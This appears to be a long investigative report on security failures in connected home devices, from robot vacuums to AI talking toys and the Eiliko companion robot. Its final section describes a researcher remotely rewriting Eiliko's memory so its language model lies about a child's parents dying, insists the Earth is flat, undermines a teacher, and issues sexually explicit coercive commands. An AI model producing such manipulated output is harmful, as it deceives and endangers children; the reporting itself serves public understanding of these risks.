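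Lomas had expected criminals to go after the data rather than the locks. They may have taken the data too, since copying the database, unlike seizing the locks, would not have alerted the owners.

A blackmailer would first have to identify the people in the camera footage. That takes work even for police, who had traced only 58 locations when they announced the arrests. Strangers will pay for the footage without knowing who is in it. Police said two of the four suspects sold footage and the other two kept what they had recorded. The published accounts contain no report of a demand to anyone on camera.

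Others have made money from home footage in the same way. The year before the arrests, hundreds of private videos from Korean homes, Pilates studios and delivery rooms appeared on illegal Chinese streaming sites. Sellers in China have used social media to sell footage from tens of thousands of cameras in the country. Ransom demands are less well documented in this field. The evidence includes notes left in the database of the talking-toy maker CloudPets and researchers' demonstration of ransomware on a social robot.

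This evidence suggests that someone who breaks into thousands of cameras is unlikely to blackmail any particular owner. But it comes from a few cases that came to light, and it may not apply to intruders who know their victims. A former partner who still has the camera password already knows whom the footage shows and where to send a threat. Better tools for matching faces to names could also let strangers use anonymous footage for blackmail.

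Selling a video can also lead to blackmail later. Once it is online, any viewer who recognises the person in it can threaten them, even if the intruder never learned their name. The Korean police promised to investigate further offences against people in the footage and offered to help them get it removed.

The Korean crime figures don't show how often people are blackmailed with footage from home devices. Police made nearly 50,000 arrests between 2011 and 2022 over the use of cameras to create sexually explicit material, according to The Star. That total doesn't separate hacked home cameras from hidden ones in toilets and motels, or show how many offenders demanded money. The figures for the four suspects cover cameras, videos and earnings, but not threats. To measure this kind of blackmail, police or a victims' service would need to record the source of the images behind each demand. Victims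 often couldn't tell them, because a still from a bedroom doesn't reveal whether it came from a hacked camera, a stolen phone or someone who had been in the room.

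## Robot vacuums: DJI Romo, Ecovacs, Shark and Roomba

Unlike the home cameras in the Korean case, which each watched one room, a robot vacuum with a camera carries it through every room, close to the floor, often several times a week. Many models use the camera to spot cables, shoes and pet mess, and they map the home to find their way around. Vacuums are the most common machines that move a camera through a home by themselves. A researcher who monitored part of Shark's network for one day counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers, though not every Shark has a camera.

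### Roomba: the people who label the pictures

In 2020 the American company iRobot was developing its Roomba J7 series and needed pictures of real homes to teach the software to recognise obstacles. Employees and recruited testers ran development versions of the vacuum at home. Eileen Guo, who investigated what happened to the pictures, told Marketplace that they went to iRobot's servers and then to outside firms such as Scale AI, which pays gig workers to label objects in images. iRobot sent Scale AI more than two million images, according to HotHardware.

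Workers in Venezuela posted at least 15 of these images to Facebook and Discord groups where they discussed their work. One showed a woman on the toilet and others showed a child. The workers needed to see the images to do their job, so nobody had to break into anything to get them.

iRobot confirmed that the images came from its robots. In a LinkedIn post, *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development*, chief executive Colin Angle argued that training required such images, and that they came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. The company had already ended its contract with Scale AI, shortly after Guo's magazine asked about the pictures.

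MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that nearly a dozen testers then contacted the magazine to say they felt misled. About half a dozen of them shared iRobot's general test agreement with it. The testers had agreed to let iRobot use their images for machine learning, and iRobot had promised to vet its suppliers and bind them to strict confidentiality. But the agreement never explicitly mentioned that people would look at the images. iRobot's spokesman said that tests involving labelling had their own terms, but the company would not release the agreements covering the 15 leaked images, so outsiders can't check his claim.

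Some testers had understood the arrangement. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, knew that someone would tag the videos and thought iRobot had been open about collecting them. He objected to a contractor being able to export the images. This is a stronger complaint than the one about wording, because testers who fully understood and agreed to the labelling still hadn't agreed to a leak. A tester also couldn't consent for everyone else in the house. iRobot asked a lot of parents in return for a $30 gift card, encouraging participants to remove anything sensitive, "including children", from any space where the robot operated.

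Angle's distinction between testers and customers matters, because there is no sign that pictures from ordinary owners' Roombas leaked this way. It is less reassuring about how iRobot controlled its suppliers. In 2022 Mozilla hired a security firm to examine another model, the Roomba i3, and the firm found no issues, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*. But a test of the vacuum would have missed this problem, which began after the pictures had left the device.

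iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Angle, who had left by then, mainly blamed Chinese competition, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘It’s a cage match’*.

### Ecovacs: a warning, a test and a voice in the living room

In December 2023, the security researcher Dennis Giese told Ecovacs, one of those Chinese competitors, that an outsider could break into its vacuums and robot lawnmowers over Bluetooth and use their cameras and microphones. The flaw was still unfixed in autumn 2024, according to Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you*.

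Julian Fell, a reporter for the Australian broadcaster ABC, then tested Giese's method, with permission, on a vacuum owned by Sean Kelly, a father of young twins. Fell's team silently photographed Kelly through the machine without entering the building. *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Loosley, 2024) reproduces Fell's report, published on 4 October 2024.

Within days of the test, the ABC also reported that someone had taken over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in American homes. The intruder used the live cameras, chased pets with the machines and shouted racial slurs through the speakers. One owner restarted his vacuum and reset his password, but the trouble continued, according to Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024). He thought the intruder was "a kid, maybe a teenager".

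This is confirmed exploitation, apparently for fun. The shouting gave the intruder away. Someone who only watched would have been much harder to notice, so there may be other victims.

Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an intruder tries passwords stolen from other websites in case people have reused them. That doesn't fit easily with the owner's story, because a new password should have shut out anyone relying on the old one, but it could still be right if Ecovacs let existing logins survive a password change. Giese's Bluetooth method is an unlikely alternative, since an intruder would need to get within radio range of each home. In January 2025, thirteen months after Giese's warning, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025).

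Fell also found that Ecovacs collected photos, videos and voice recordings from inside customers' homes to train its AI. The company replied that users were "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme, according to *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*. The leaked iRobot pictures, by contrast, came from testers. Fixing every flaw in the vacuum would not protect the material Ecovacs collected from a careless supplier.

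Several makers' robot vacuums have security flaws, but the problem is avoidable. South Korean government agencies tested six models, four Chinese and two Korean, and found serious weaknesses in those from Ecovacs, Narwal and Dreame. The worst let a hacker remotely switch on the camera of Dreame's X50 Ultra, according to ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*. The Samsung and LG models scored well, and the fourth Chinese model, from Roborock, did fine.

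### DJI Romo: the owner of 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy for a holiday-rental company, wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his new Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI. To write his own remote-control app, he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers. He then extracted the digital token that proved he owned his Romo. DJI's servers accepted the token but also gave him access to other people's vacuums. This was an authorisation fault, like the one behind Lovense's email leak.

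Azdoufal demonstrated this to Sean Hollister of The Verge on 10 February 2026. Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reproduces Hollister's report in full. After nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had listed 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages, which included each machine's serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. In total, he had access to more than 10,000 devices, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

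Hollister suspected at first that the AI had invented the robots. He asked a colleague, Thomas Ricker, for the serial number of a Romo Ricker had been reviewing. With only that number, Azdoufal could tell that the machine was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of Ricker's home, in another country. He could also get a vacuum's rough location from its internet address.

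The evidence about video and sound is narrower than headlines about thousands of hijacked vacuums suggest. Azdoufal said he could look and listen through the machines' live feeds and had tried this with a friend. During the demonstration he opened the camera on his own Romo without its security PIN, walked into the room and waved. Gonzague Dambricourt, a French technology executive, said a limited version of Azdoufal's app had let him watch through his own Romo. By then DJI had blocked access to the camera and microphone on Ricker's machine. Nobody has shown that Azdoufal watched any strangers, though he could apparently have watched thousands.

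### "Resolved last week"

About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI sent Hollister a statement that "the issue was resolved last week". Then the thousands of robots appeared on Azdoufal's map. DJI later said that its first repair, on 8 February, had missed some servers and that it fixed those on 10 February. By the next morning Azdoufal could no longer reach any robots, including his own. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, noted that DJI had also announced a fix in 2017 while an exposure was still active.

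DJI says it found the fault during a routine review in late January, and that two independent researchers reported it later. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. If DJI is right, it knew for at least a week that strangers could reach cameras in customers' homes before it installed even a partial fix.

DJI's account of possible misuse has also changed. It first told The Verge that unauthorised access to live video was "extremely rare" and that nearly all of it came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI later wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that the activity was "primarily" researchers' testing and that it had found no evidence of misuse, but it no longer mentioned the exceptions. Its records were evidently good enough to tell researchers from other visitors, so it could presumably say more about the exceptions, such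 as whether it had warned the owners.

The company also stressed that Romos encrypted everything they sent and that it stored the data on US servers. Such encryption stops someone from eavesdropping on the connection, but it gave no protection here because DJI's own servers were sending the data to the wrong customer. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, pointed out that storing data in America doesn't prevent DJI employees in China from reading it.

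Azdoufal posted his discoveries on social media as he made them instead of following coordinated disclosure, and said that following the rules would probably have kept the breach open for much longer. Lovense's record gives that claim some support, but his posts could have alerted other people while the machines were still exposed. DJI nevertheless agreed to pay him $30,000 for one of his findings, without saying publicly which one, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). When Hollister's report appeared, Azdoufal said that DJI had left other flaws open. One let owners view their own camera without the PIN, and Hollister thought another was too serious to describe.

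The Romo received several security certificates in 2025, before any of this became public. They included the highest rating from the American testing company UL Solutions, according to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*. DJI has since had another testing firm, TÜV SÜD, try to break into the Romo P2 and its app, and reports that the firm found only low-risk problems. DJI has also announced a mode that processes video and maps on the vacuum without uploading them. This would protect owners who use it better than another certificate would, because a server fault can't expose pictures that weren't uploaded.

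### Shark: what 1.5 million serial numbers mean

A researcher known as tokay0 found a related fault in vacuums made by the American company SharkNinja. Each vacuum held a certificate, a digital credential that identified it to the company's systems on Amazon's cloud. SharkNinja failed to limit each certificate to its own vacuum, so a certificate taken from one could be used to send commands to others in the same Amazon region, a geographical cluster of data centres. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this to a key for one private inbox that also opens everyone else's.

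An attacker first had to extract a certificate by hand from a vacuum, which could be one the attacker had bought. The rest of the attack worked remotely. Using two of his own vacuums, tokay0 took control of the second and watched through its camera. On compatible models, an intruder could also have taken the stored home map and the Wi-Fi password, which might have helped them reach other devices in the house.

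He then watched one region for 24 hours and counted the serial numbers of 1,517,605 machines connected to SharkNinja's systems. Of these, 673,816, or 44%, gave a reply linked to the command feature, which suggests that they had the feature an attacker would need. The counts don't show whether anyone had broken into the machines or how many had cameras. For a machine without a camera, the risk was that an attacker could control it, not see into the home. CyberInsider nevertheless published a headline about "millions" of vulnerable Sharks.

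The count could also underestimate exposure, because it left out other regions and any machine that was offline that day. The researcher wrote that the number of affected devices was hard to estimate, and that it was even harder to tell which ones carried the faulty certificates. But an attacker needed only one faulty certificate to send commands to many machines, so the number of faulty certificates would not show how many homes were at risk. The exposure can fairly be called very large, though there is no public evidence of exploitation.

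News reports differ on how he obtained the replies. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes them as answers to a "command probe", while Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says he observed the machines' communication with the cloud. The difference matters ethically because sending even a harmless probe to strangers' vacuums is more intrusive than observing them. Both outlets say he did not test or compromise those machines.

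tokay0 reported the fault on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja acknowledged it on 12 March and told him in late April that it was reviewing the report. In July it promised to give him a completion date by the 10th, then failed to do so. He also said that it had played down the severity. He published on 13 July, and SharkNinja repaired the fault on 20 July, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. The repair therefore came 141 days after the report but only seven days after publication. Owners had nothing to install.

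SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware and Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". In the parts of the statement they printed, the company didn't explain the delay or mention any search for past intruders. DJI had also given incomplete answers, but it provided dates, a cause and some account of who had used the fault.

### What the AI assistant contributed

Popular Science's article on the Romo case, *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, warned that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit flaws. Lichtenberg (2026) made the same point in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*.

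They are probably right, though Azdoufal is an awkward example because he was hardly a beginner. He isn't a security professional, but he works with AI and was able to build his own app. Claude Code helped him work out how an undocumented system communicates, which was the slow part. Specialists can do this by hand, but it takes patience and experience that most vacuum owners don't have. Finding the fault took no ingenuity, because other people's robots showed up once his app connected. Nobody has repeated the exercise without an AI assistant, so we can only guess how much time or skill it saved him.

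AI tools may matter most because they increase the number of people who examine these devices. Before such tools, someone who wanted to drive a vacuum with a game controller might well have given up after an evening. Now more hobbyists will finish the job, and some will find a fault by accident. They may not know the usual rules for reporting it, or may not care to follow them. Azdoufal, who didn't follow them, went on to examine Eiliko, the desktop companion. Criminals can use the same tools, but none of the published accounts of these four cases describes one doing so.

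Makers can use AI too, and they have an advantage over outsiders because they can give it their own servers' source code. Authorisation faults are hard for older automated tools to find because the software does the wrong thing without crashing. In December 2026 Anthropic reported on how well its Claude models find errors of this general kind, known as logic bugs. When researchers simply pointed Claude at the code, it found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A maker could also run a much simpler check before launch by logging in as one customer and requesting access to another customer's vacuum.

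Finding more faults will help owners only if makers repair them. In the new database of robot weaknesses, 127 of the 255 robot-specific entries, or about half, have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The true share could be higher, because some makers may have repaired faults without announcing it. SharkNinja had a detailed report in March, but its customers' vacuums stayed exposed until July.

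## Talking toys: from CloudPets to Bondu

A talking toy can draw information out of a child by asking questions, whereas a robot vacuum only records what happens in front of it. This mattered less ten years ago, when toys could follow only narrow scripts. Now they can keep a six-year-old chatting about her day. The toy scandals of 2015 to 2017 mostly involved recorded voices. In the Bondu case of January 2026, outsiders could read whole conversations and the notes about the child stored with them.

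### Hello Barbie and Cayla

Mattel's Hello Barbie made headlines around the end of 2015 because critics objected that it was designed to record children's voices and send the recordings over the internet.

My Friend Cayla, another talking doll, drew a harsher response. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that Cayla and a toy called i-Que failed basic consumer, security and privacy standards, according to BEUC's *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* (2017). On 17 February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced that it had banned Cayla as a concealed surveillance device. German law prohibits objects that pass for something else and are particularly suited to secretly recording people, so the regulator did not have to show that anyone had used a Cayla to spy. It warned that the maker could advertise to children through such a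 toy, and that anyone nearby could listen in if the Bluetooth connection was poorly protected.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, welcomed the ban but complained that parents would struggle to get their money back. It said the regulator was asking parents to destroy the doll. In its own, milder announcement, the regulator said it assumed parents would make sure the doll posed no risk, planned no proceedings against them and had not asked shops for buyers' names.

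A ban on disguised microphones is less suited to newer toys. Parents who buy a Bondu know that it listens, and its security flaws were in the maker's online systems.

### CloudPets: two million recordings and three ransom notes

CloudPets were stuffed animals that let children and their families exchange voice messages through a phone app. Their maker, Spiral Toys, left a customer database on the open internet without a password. Troy Hunt, who runs a service that tells people when their data has leaked, reported in *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed* that the database listed 821,296 accounts and referred to 2,182,337 recordings. It also contained children's names, the day and month of their birth, and their relationships to the people allowed to send them messages.

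The sound files were stored elsewhere, but the database listed their locations, and the storage service did not check who requested them. Hunt listened only to messages whose owners had given him permission. In one, a girl who sounded about four said, "Hello mommy and daddy, I love you so much."

Two people tried four times to warn the company between 30 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, including once through its hosting provider, and got no answer. On 7 January someone deleted the databases and left a new one called "PLEASE_READ". Two more such notices appeared the next day. Hunt never saw the text of the notes because the search engine he relied on had recorded only the databases' names. But extortionists were using the same name on many other unprotected systems at the time, with a message demanding one bitcoin for the return of the data, so he reasonably inferred that CloudPets had received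 the same demand.

This was exploitation, but the extortionists were apparently targeting the company. They were attacking unprotected databases of every kind and may not have noticed that this one belonged to a toy maker. The published accounts describe no threats to parents. Families faced a separate risk from copies of the data. Hunt had received about 583,000 of the account records from someone in circles that trade stolen data, and he could not tell how many others had them.

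Mark Myers, the chief executive of Spiral Toys, called reports of leaked recordings "completely false", according to Consumerist's *CloudPets “Smart” Toys Leak More Than 2M Voice Recordings, Other Personal Data* (2017). Hunt thought Myers meant that the sound files were not in the exposed database, which was true, but the database showed where to find them. Myers also said that the company had never received the warnings. Hunt found that Spiral Toys had not told parents about the breach, although California, where it was based, required companies to report such breaches to residents. By then the company's shares had lost more than 99% of their peak value, and Hunt suspected that it had nearly stopped operating.

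### Bondu: a staff console open to anyone

Bondu markets its talking stuffed dinosaur for children aged three to nine. In January 2026 a woman who had pre-ordered two of them asked her neighbour, a security researcher, whether they were safe. The researcher, Thacker (2026), writes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that his first impression was good because the company had a safety page and advertised two certifications. He then asked a friend, Joel Margolis, to help examine the back end.

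After about half an hour, Margolis found a web page with a Google login button. He assumed it was for parents, but the login opened the console that Bondu's staff used to run the product. This was another authorisation fault, because the console accepted any Google account.

The console held at least 50,000 transcripts, covering virtually every conversation children had had with the toy except those that parents or staff had deleted, according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026). It also held each child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes, the names of family members, the child's name for the toy, and the goals parents had set for the child. The console showed each toy's approximate location and whether it was awake, and could be used to restart toys or update their software, though Thacker does not describe doing either. He and Margolis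 also found a second authorisation fault, which exposed any child's profile.

Margolis emailed Bondu's support address at 4.43 pm on Saturday 10 January. An hour later he contacted the chief executive, Fateen Anam Rafid, on LinkedIn, and at 6.44 pm he emailed him the report. Ten minutes later, Bondu took the console offline. By the next day it had fixed both faults, along with others it had found itself. Thacker praised the company's response and some of its design choices. Nobody could use the console to listen through a toy's microphone or change its words during a live conversation, and Bondu automatically deleted sound recordings after a set period. But it kept the transcripts, which contained much of the same information in a more readable form.

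Bondu said it had hired a security firm and added monitoring. It also said it saw "no evidence" of other access. That claim is more convincing than Lovense's because Thacker says Bondu checked the console's access logs and found only the researchers' visits. But he does not say how far back the logs went. For the second fault, he says Bondu searched for similar flaws but does not say whether it looked for past intruders.

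### The senators' questions

On 3 February Senator Maggie Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Bondu asking for the basis of its claim that it had detected no unauthorised access. She also asked how many children the exposure affected, whether Bondu had told its customers, how long it kept transcripts, and whether it had used AI tools to program the console. The letter set a deadline of 23 February, and Bondu does not appear to have published a reply.

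Hassan also questioned Bondu's promise that only "authorized core team members" who needed personal data could see it. Thacker had learned that the whole team shared customer support work and therefore had access. The promise could be literally true if everyone counted as a core team member, but parents would probably have pictured a smaller group.

Hassan asked whether Bondu monitored conversations for signs of child abuse, how often it had alerted the police, and whether it checked that parents were not deleting evidence of a crime. A child might tell a toy about violence at home, and the parent responsible could then erase the conversation. Keeping and reviewing transcripts might help that child, but it would leave every other child's private remarks on a server for longer.

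A week later two other senators sent Miko their letter about its toy's publicly accessible replies. Their staff had found the files by testing a Miko 3. According to the letter (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), thousands, if not tens of thousands, of conversations were affected, going back to December 2025. Miko removed public access after receiving the letter, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*. 700WLW reported that the company denied a breach, although NBC News had been able to follow conversations from the toy's replies alone.

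### What a transcript reveals

CloudPets exposed more than 40 times as many recordings as Bondu did transcripts, but the Bondu leak probably revealed more about each child. A CloudPets message was a short greeting or song for a relative who already knew the child. A conversation with a Bondu toy can go on longer because the toy can keep asking questions. Children may also tell the toy things a relative would already know. A girl talking about Auntie Jo, for example, may explain that Jo looks after her on Thursdays while her mother works.

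Text is also easier to search than sound. Anyone with 50,000 transcripts can find every mention of a word in seconds, though cheap transcription software now makes recordings almost as easy to search. The difference matters more for larger archives, such as the 13 million conversations that the servers behind Eiliko exposed, according to TechSpot.

The goals parents set may be as sensitive as anything the child says. A parent who asks the toy to help with bedtime fears, for example, has recorded a vulnerability the child may never have mentioned. Bondu used this profile to make the toy respond like someone who knew the child, and the same profile could help a stranger talk to the child in the same way.

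Children, like adults, judge whether someone is genuine partly by what that person knows, but children have fewer ways to check. Someone who knew a boy's name for his dinosaur, his grandmother's name and what had upset him that week might pass for a family friend. Hassan quoted one of the Bondu researchers, who warned that such information "lets someone lure a child into a really dangerous situation". Hassan added that thieves use children's identities to take out loans, which the victims may not discover until they are adults. Both dangers are plausible, but none of the published accounts describes anyone using a toy's transcripts to approach a child or steal an identity.

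### A stranger on the screen

In February 2024 the security company Kaspersky announced that a popular children's robot, which it did not name, could have let strangers contact children. Kaspersky's *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously* describes a wheeled robot with a camera, a microphone and a large touchscreen for a face. Parents could use it to video-call their children, but the maker's server did not properly check that the caller was a parent.

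According to Kaspersky's *Smart toy vulnerabilities could let cybercriminals video-chat with kids* (2024), the child would have had to accept the call. This is some protection, but perhaps not much if calls on that screen normally came from a parent. Kaspersky warned that a caller might persuade a child to leave home or do something risky. The server also gave out the child's name, age and gender, and the parents' email address and phone number.

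Other weaknesses could have let an intruder take over an account. Parents would have lost access to the robot until they contacted customer support, and the intruder could then have taken over the account again. A sliding camera cover would have stopped a stranger from seeing the child, but not from talking to her. The maker fixed all the flaws after Kaspersky reported them, and Kaspersky did not report that anyone had exploited them.

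Similar problems may be common. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) commissioned the security firm 7ASecurity to examine ten popular connected toys, and the firm found widespread weaknesses. In many cases, the foundation said, someone could spy on a family or manipulate what a child saw or heard. Only a few of the toys resembled Bondu. The ten included the Miko Mini robot, but also a phone-controlled paper aeroplane and a connected Rubik's Cube.

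### What children tell a toy

The risk to a child depends partly on how much the child confides in the toy. The study *Toys that listen, talk, and play* offers some early evidence. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Washington watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Curio's toys Grem, Grok and Gabbo. The children treated the toys rather like new classmates, introducing themselves and asking about birthdays and favourite colours. One girl, called Ivy in the study, was disappointed that a toy had no phone number because she wanted it to be able to call the children.

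Children can reveal personal details even when they are not confiding in a toy. A boy called Elias teased one of the toys by insisting that he was in college and it was in pre-kindergarten. When it didn't understand, he told it how far away his school was. Another time, Grem answered Ivy but called her Nina, the name of another girl in the group. A transcript of that exchange might attribute one child's words to another. A toy's records can also include visiting friends whose parents never agreed to its use, and Hassan asked Bondu how it protected those children.

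The researchers gave children unfinished comics, including one in which a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. Elias saw this as a betrayal and drew himself throwing the toy in the trash. Ivy thought the toy should apologise, and imagined leaving it alone in the playroom and telling it no more secrets. Both children evidently expected a toy to keep a secret, but a toy like Bondu sends the secret to its maker before it replies. Earlier research cited in the study found that children worry about voice assistants but often don't understand how the assistants record and store what people say.

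The children were not especially trusting, though. They gave the toys impossible sums and called the toys fake, and one boy asked a toy whether it was evil. The toys also often misheard the children or kept talking when told to stop, which may have discouraged the children from confiding in them. The sessions were short, with adults and other children present, so they can't show what a child alone in bed would tell a toy after months of friendly conversation.

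### The advice to parents

Common Sense Media (2026) advises parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 or under, and to use "extreme caution" before buying one for a child aged 6 to 12. In its tests, 27% of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. In its full assessment, it also objects to toys that limit free use to 30 hours a month, because a child's attachment to the toy then gives parents a reason to pay for more time. In its survey, 80% of parents were at least moderately concerned about hacking and other security risks.

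Curio responded that it designs its products with "parent permission and control at the center" and had worked with an outside organisation on good practice for children's online safety, Education Week reported. Bondu says on its website that it tested its toy with thousands of families over 18 months without receiving any reports of unsafe or inappropriate behaviour. Even if that is accurate, it concerns only what the toy says, which families can notice. They would have no way of knowing that strangers could read the conversations.

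Talking toys also still give unsuitable answers. In November 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on tests of seven chatbot toys. Two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, although these toys are meant for long conversations.

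Parents who already own such a toy can regularly delete its stored conversations. Bondu says its app lets them do this "at any time with ease", according to Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy*. Deletion evidently helped in January, since deleted conversations did not appear in the open console. Hassan asked whether Bondu could still recover them.

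## Eiliko: a desktop companion whose words could be changed remotely

In October 2026, nine months after the Bondu leak, The Verge reported that researcher Sammy Azdoufal could reach 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko talking robots. Azdoufal, who had come across the fault in DJI's Romo vacuums in February, had also remotely rewritten the memory of one reporter's Eiliko and changed its replies, which Bondu's staff console did not let anyone do during a live conversation. TechSpot summarised both Eiliko findings in one article, but the evidence that conversations were exposed covers far more robots than the evidence that replies could be changed.

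### A charm for a bag or a desk

Energize Lab, a Hong Kong company, started with Eilik, a desktop robot whose behaviour depends on three "emotional" states. Yam Hung Tang, who presented the project, said technology was making life more efficient but "something crucial" was missing, according to *Energize Lab's Eilik Aims to Be Your Emotional, Playful, EVE-Inspired Desktop Companion*.

Eiliko is Eilik's smaller successor. Notebookcheck's *Eiliko* describes a "charm bot", funded through Kickstarter, that clips onto a bag or sits on a desk and reacts to touch, voice and its owner's mood. Owners can change its shell and chat with it over Wi-Fi. *Forget Labubus…I just discovered the Eiliko and I NEED one*, in the design magazine Creative Bloq, compares its size to a keychain.

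The data Azdoufal could access included more than 31,000 children's profiles, even though the descriptions above could fit a gadget for adults. If each robot had only one user, about 46% of users would be children. The true share is uncertain because siblings, or a parent and child, may share a robot.

The 13 million conversations average about 190 per robot. That may reflect heavy use, or the service may have counted every short exchange as a conversation. The archive was about 260 times the size of Bondu's. The United States accounted for the largest share of the data, although the robot can store conversations on servers in China.

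### What the service concluded about Lucy

Energize Lab's service profiled users based on what they told their robots. The profiles gave names, ages, birthdays and occupations, as well as relationships and personality traits inferred by the software. One profile described Lucy, a 52-year-old customer service worker, as "kind, empathetic, hardworking" and as someone who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated".

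The company may well have had an innocent reason for this. A robot that is supposed to bond with its owner needs some memory of earlier conversations, and a language model can reread a short description with much less computation than months of talk. The word "currently" suggests that the service updated its descriptions as people's lives changed. Those updates would help the robot respond kindly to someone having a bad month, but they would also let an intruder identify that person.

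A stranger could learn much the same about Lucy by reading her transcripts, but at a minute each, 13 million conversations would take one person nearly 25 years to read without a break. A thief could now use a language model to read them, so stolen transcripts are closer to ready-made profiles than they were a few years ago. That would still take money and effort, whereas Energize Lab's service had already compiled the profiles.

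Profiles also make it easier to search for a kind of person, such as someone who is lonely, instead of picking a name and looking through that person's transcripts for a secret. TechSpot notes that such details could help attackers find and manipulate potential scam victims.

Azdoufal did something close to this when he searched the database of conversations for the word "suicide" and got back passages in which users had asked about death. TechSpot does not describe him searching the profiles by trait. But according to Azdoufal, the service stored the profiles alongside the conversations, together with users' email and IP addresses, so a stranger could have identified Lucy with little effort.

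Inferences can also be wrong. Lucy might have complained about her sister after one bad weekend. Her transcript would show a single remark, but a profile could describe a lasting difficulty with her family. A fraudster who contacts hundreds of people can succeed despite a few such mistakes. Lucy can't correct a profile she may not know exists, and if a stranger used it, she might not understand how they had learned something she never said directly.

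The service had also put photographs of children and short sound recordings at web addresses that anyone could open. One of the larger models in the same range as Eiliko has a camera, so the photographs probably came from that model. Some of them were unencrypted. The recordings included brief commands to the robots and a longer clip with a baby crying in the background, so the microphones also picked up people who were not talking to the robot.

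Azdoufal's search of strangers' conversations for "suicide" was much more intrusive than Hunt's handling of the CloudPets recordings. The published description of Lucy might also let a colleague or relative recognise her, if that is her real name. A count of the records and one volunteer's data would have shown the exposure almost as well, though perhaps fewer readers would have understood how personal the records were.

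### Ten minutes with a new robot

The Verge's own reporter volunteered. He bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Within minutes of the conversation, Azdoufal had a complete transcript.

This test rules out several other explanations. The conversation had only just taken place, so the transcript couldn't have come from an old leaked copy of the database. The reporter, Sean Hollister, had bought the robot himself, so Azdoufal had no obvious chance to tamper with it beforehand. Hollister also knew what he had said, so he could tell whether the transcript was genuine. He had also tested Azdoufal's claims about the Romo.

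During the conversation, Hollister asked the robot whether it ever told anyone else what he said, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me," according to LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026).

Boero (2026) treats that as a broken promise in *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, and many owners would too. But a language model produces a reply that suits the conversation, and it normally has no information about who can get into the maker's servers, so asking a companion robot whether it is private is a poor way to find out. A child is unlikely to know this, and the robot's answer might encourage her to say more.

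### "Your teacher is wrong"

Azdoufal then remotely altered the robot's memory and changed how its language model responded. The robot started calling Hollister "Martha". It told him that his parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat.

Hollister, apparently playing a child, objected that a teacher had taught him otherwise. The robot replied, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat ..." and urged him to believe "the truth instead of what they say".

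The wrong name did no harm, but it showed that the changes affected what the robot said about its owner. The story about the car accident was cruel. An adult could disprove it with a phone call, but a six-year-old whose parents were out might have to wait until they came home. The exchange about the teacher is more worrying because the robot responded to a correction by attacking the person who could have told the child the truth. It is unclear whether Azdoufal had prepared that reply or the model generated it in defense of the false claim. If the model generated it, someone who changes a robot doesn't have to anticipate the owner's objections.

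An owner has less reason to suspect an altered Eiliko than a vacuum that shouts racial slurs, because Eiliko is supposed to talk and its false statements came up in conversation. People also know that AI makes mistakes, so an owner who heard something strange might blame the model rather than an intruder.

In a later test, Azdoufal asked Hollister to reconnect the robot to the internet. The robot then gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. His request suggests that he couldn't have changed its behaviour while it was offline, so a worried owner can disconnect it. But the robot needs Wi-Fi to chat, and disconnecting it leaves past conversations on the company's servers.

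### The answers that stayed safe

The altered robot still gave two cautious answers. When Hollister asked whether he should get into a stranger's car, it warned him not to. When he asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said, "I am still learning about that topic."

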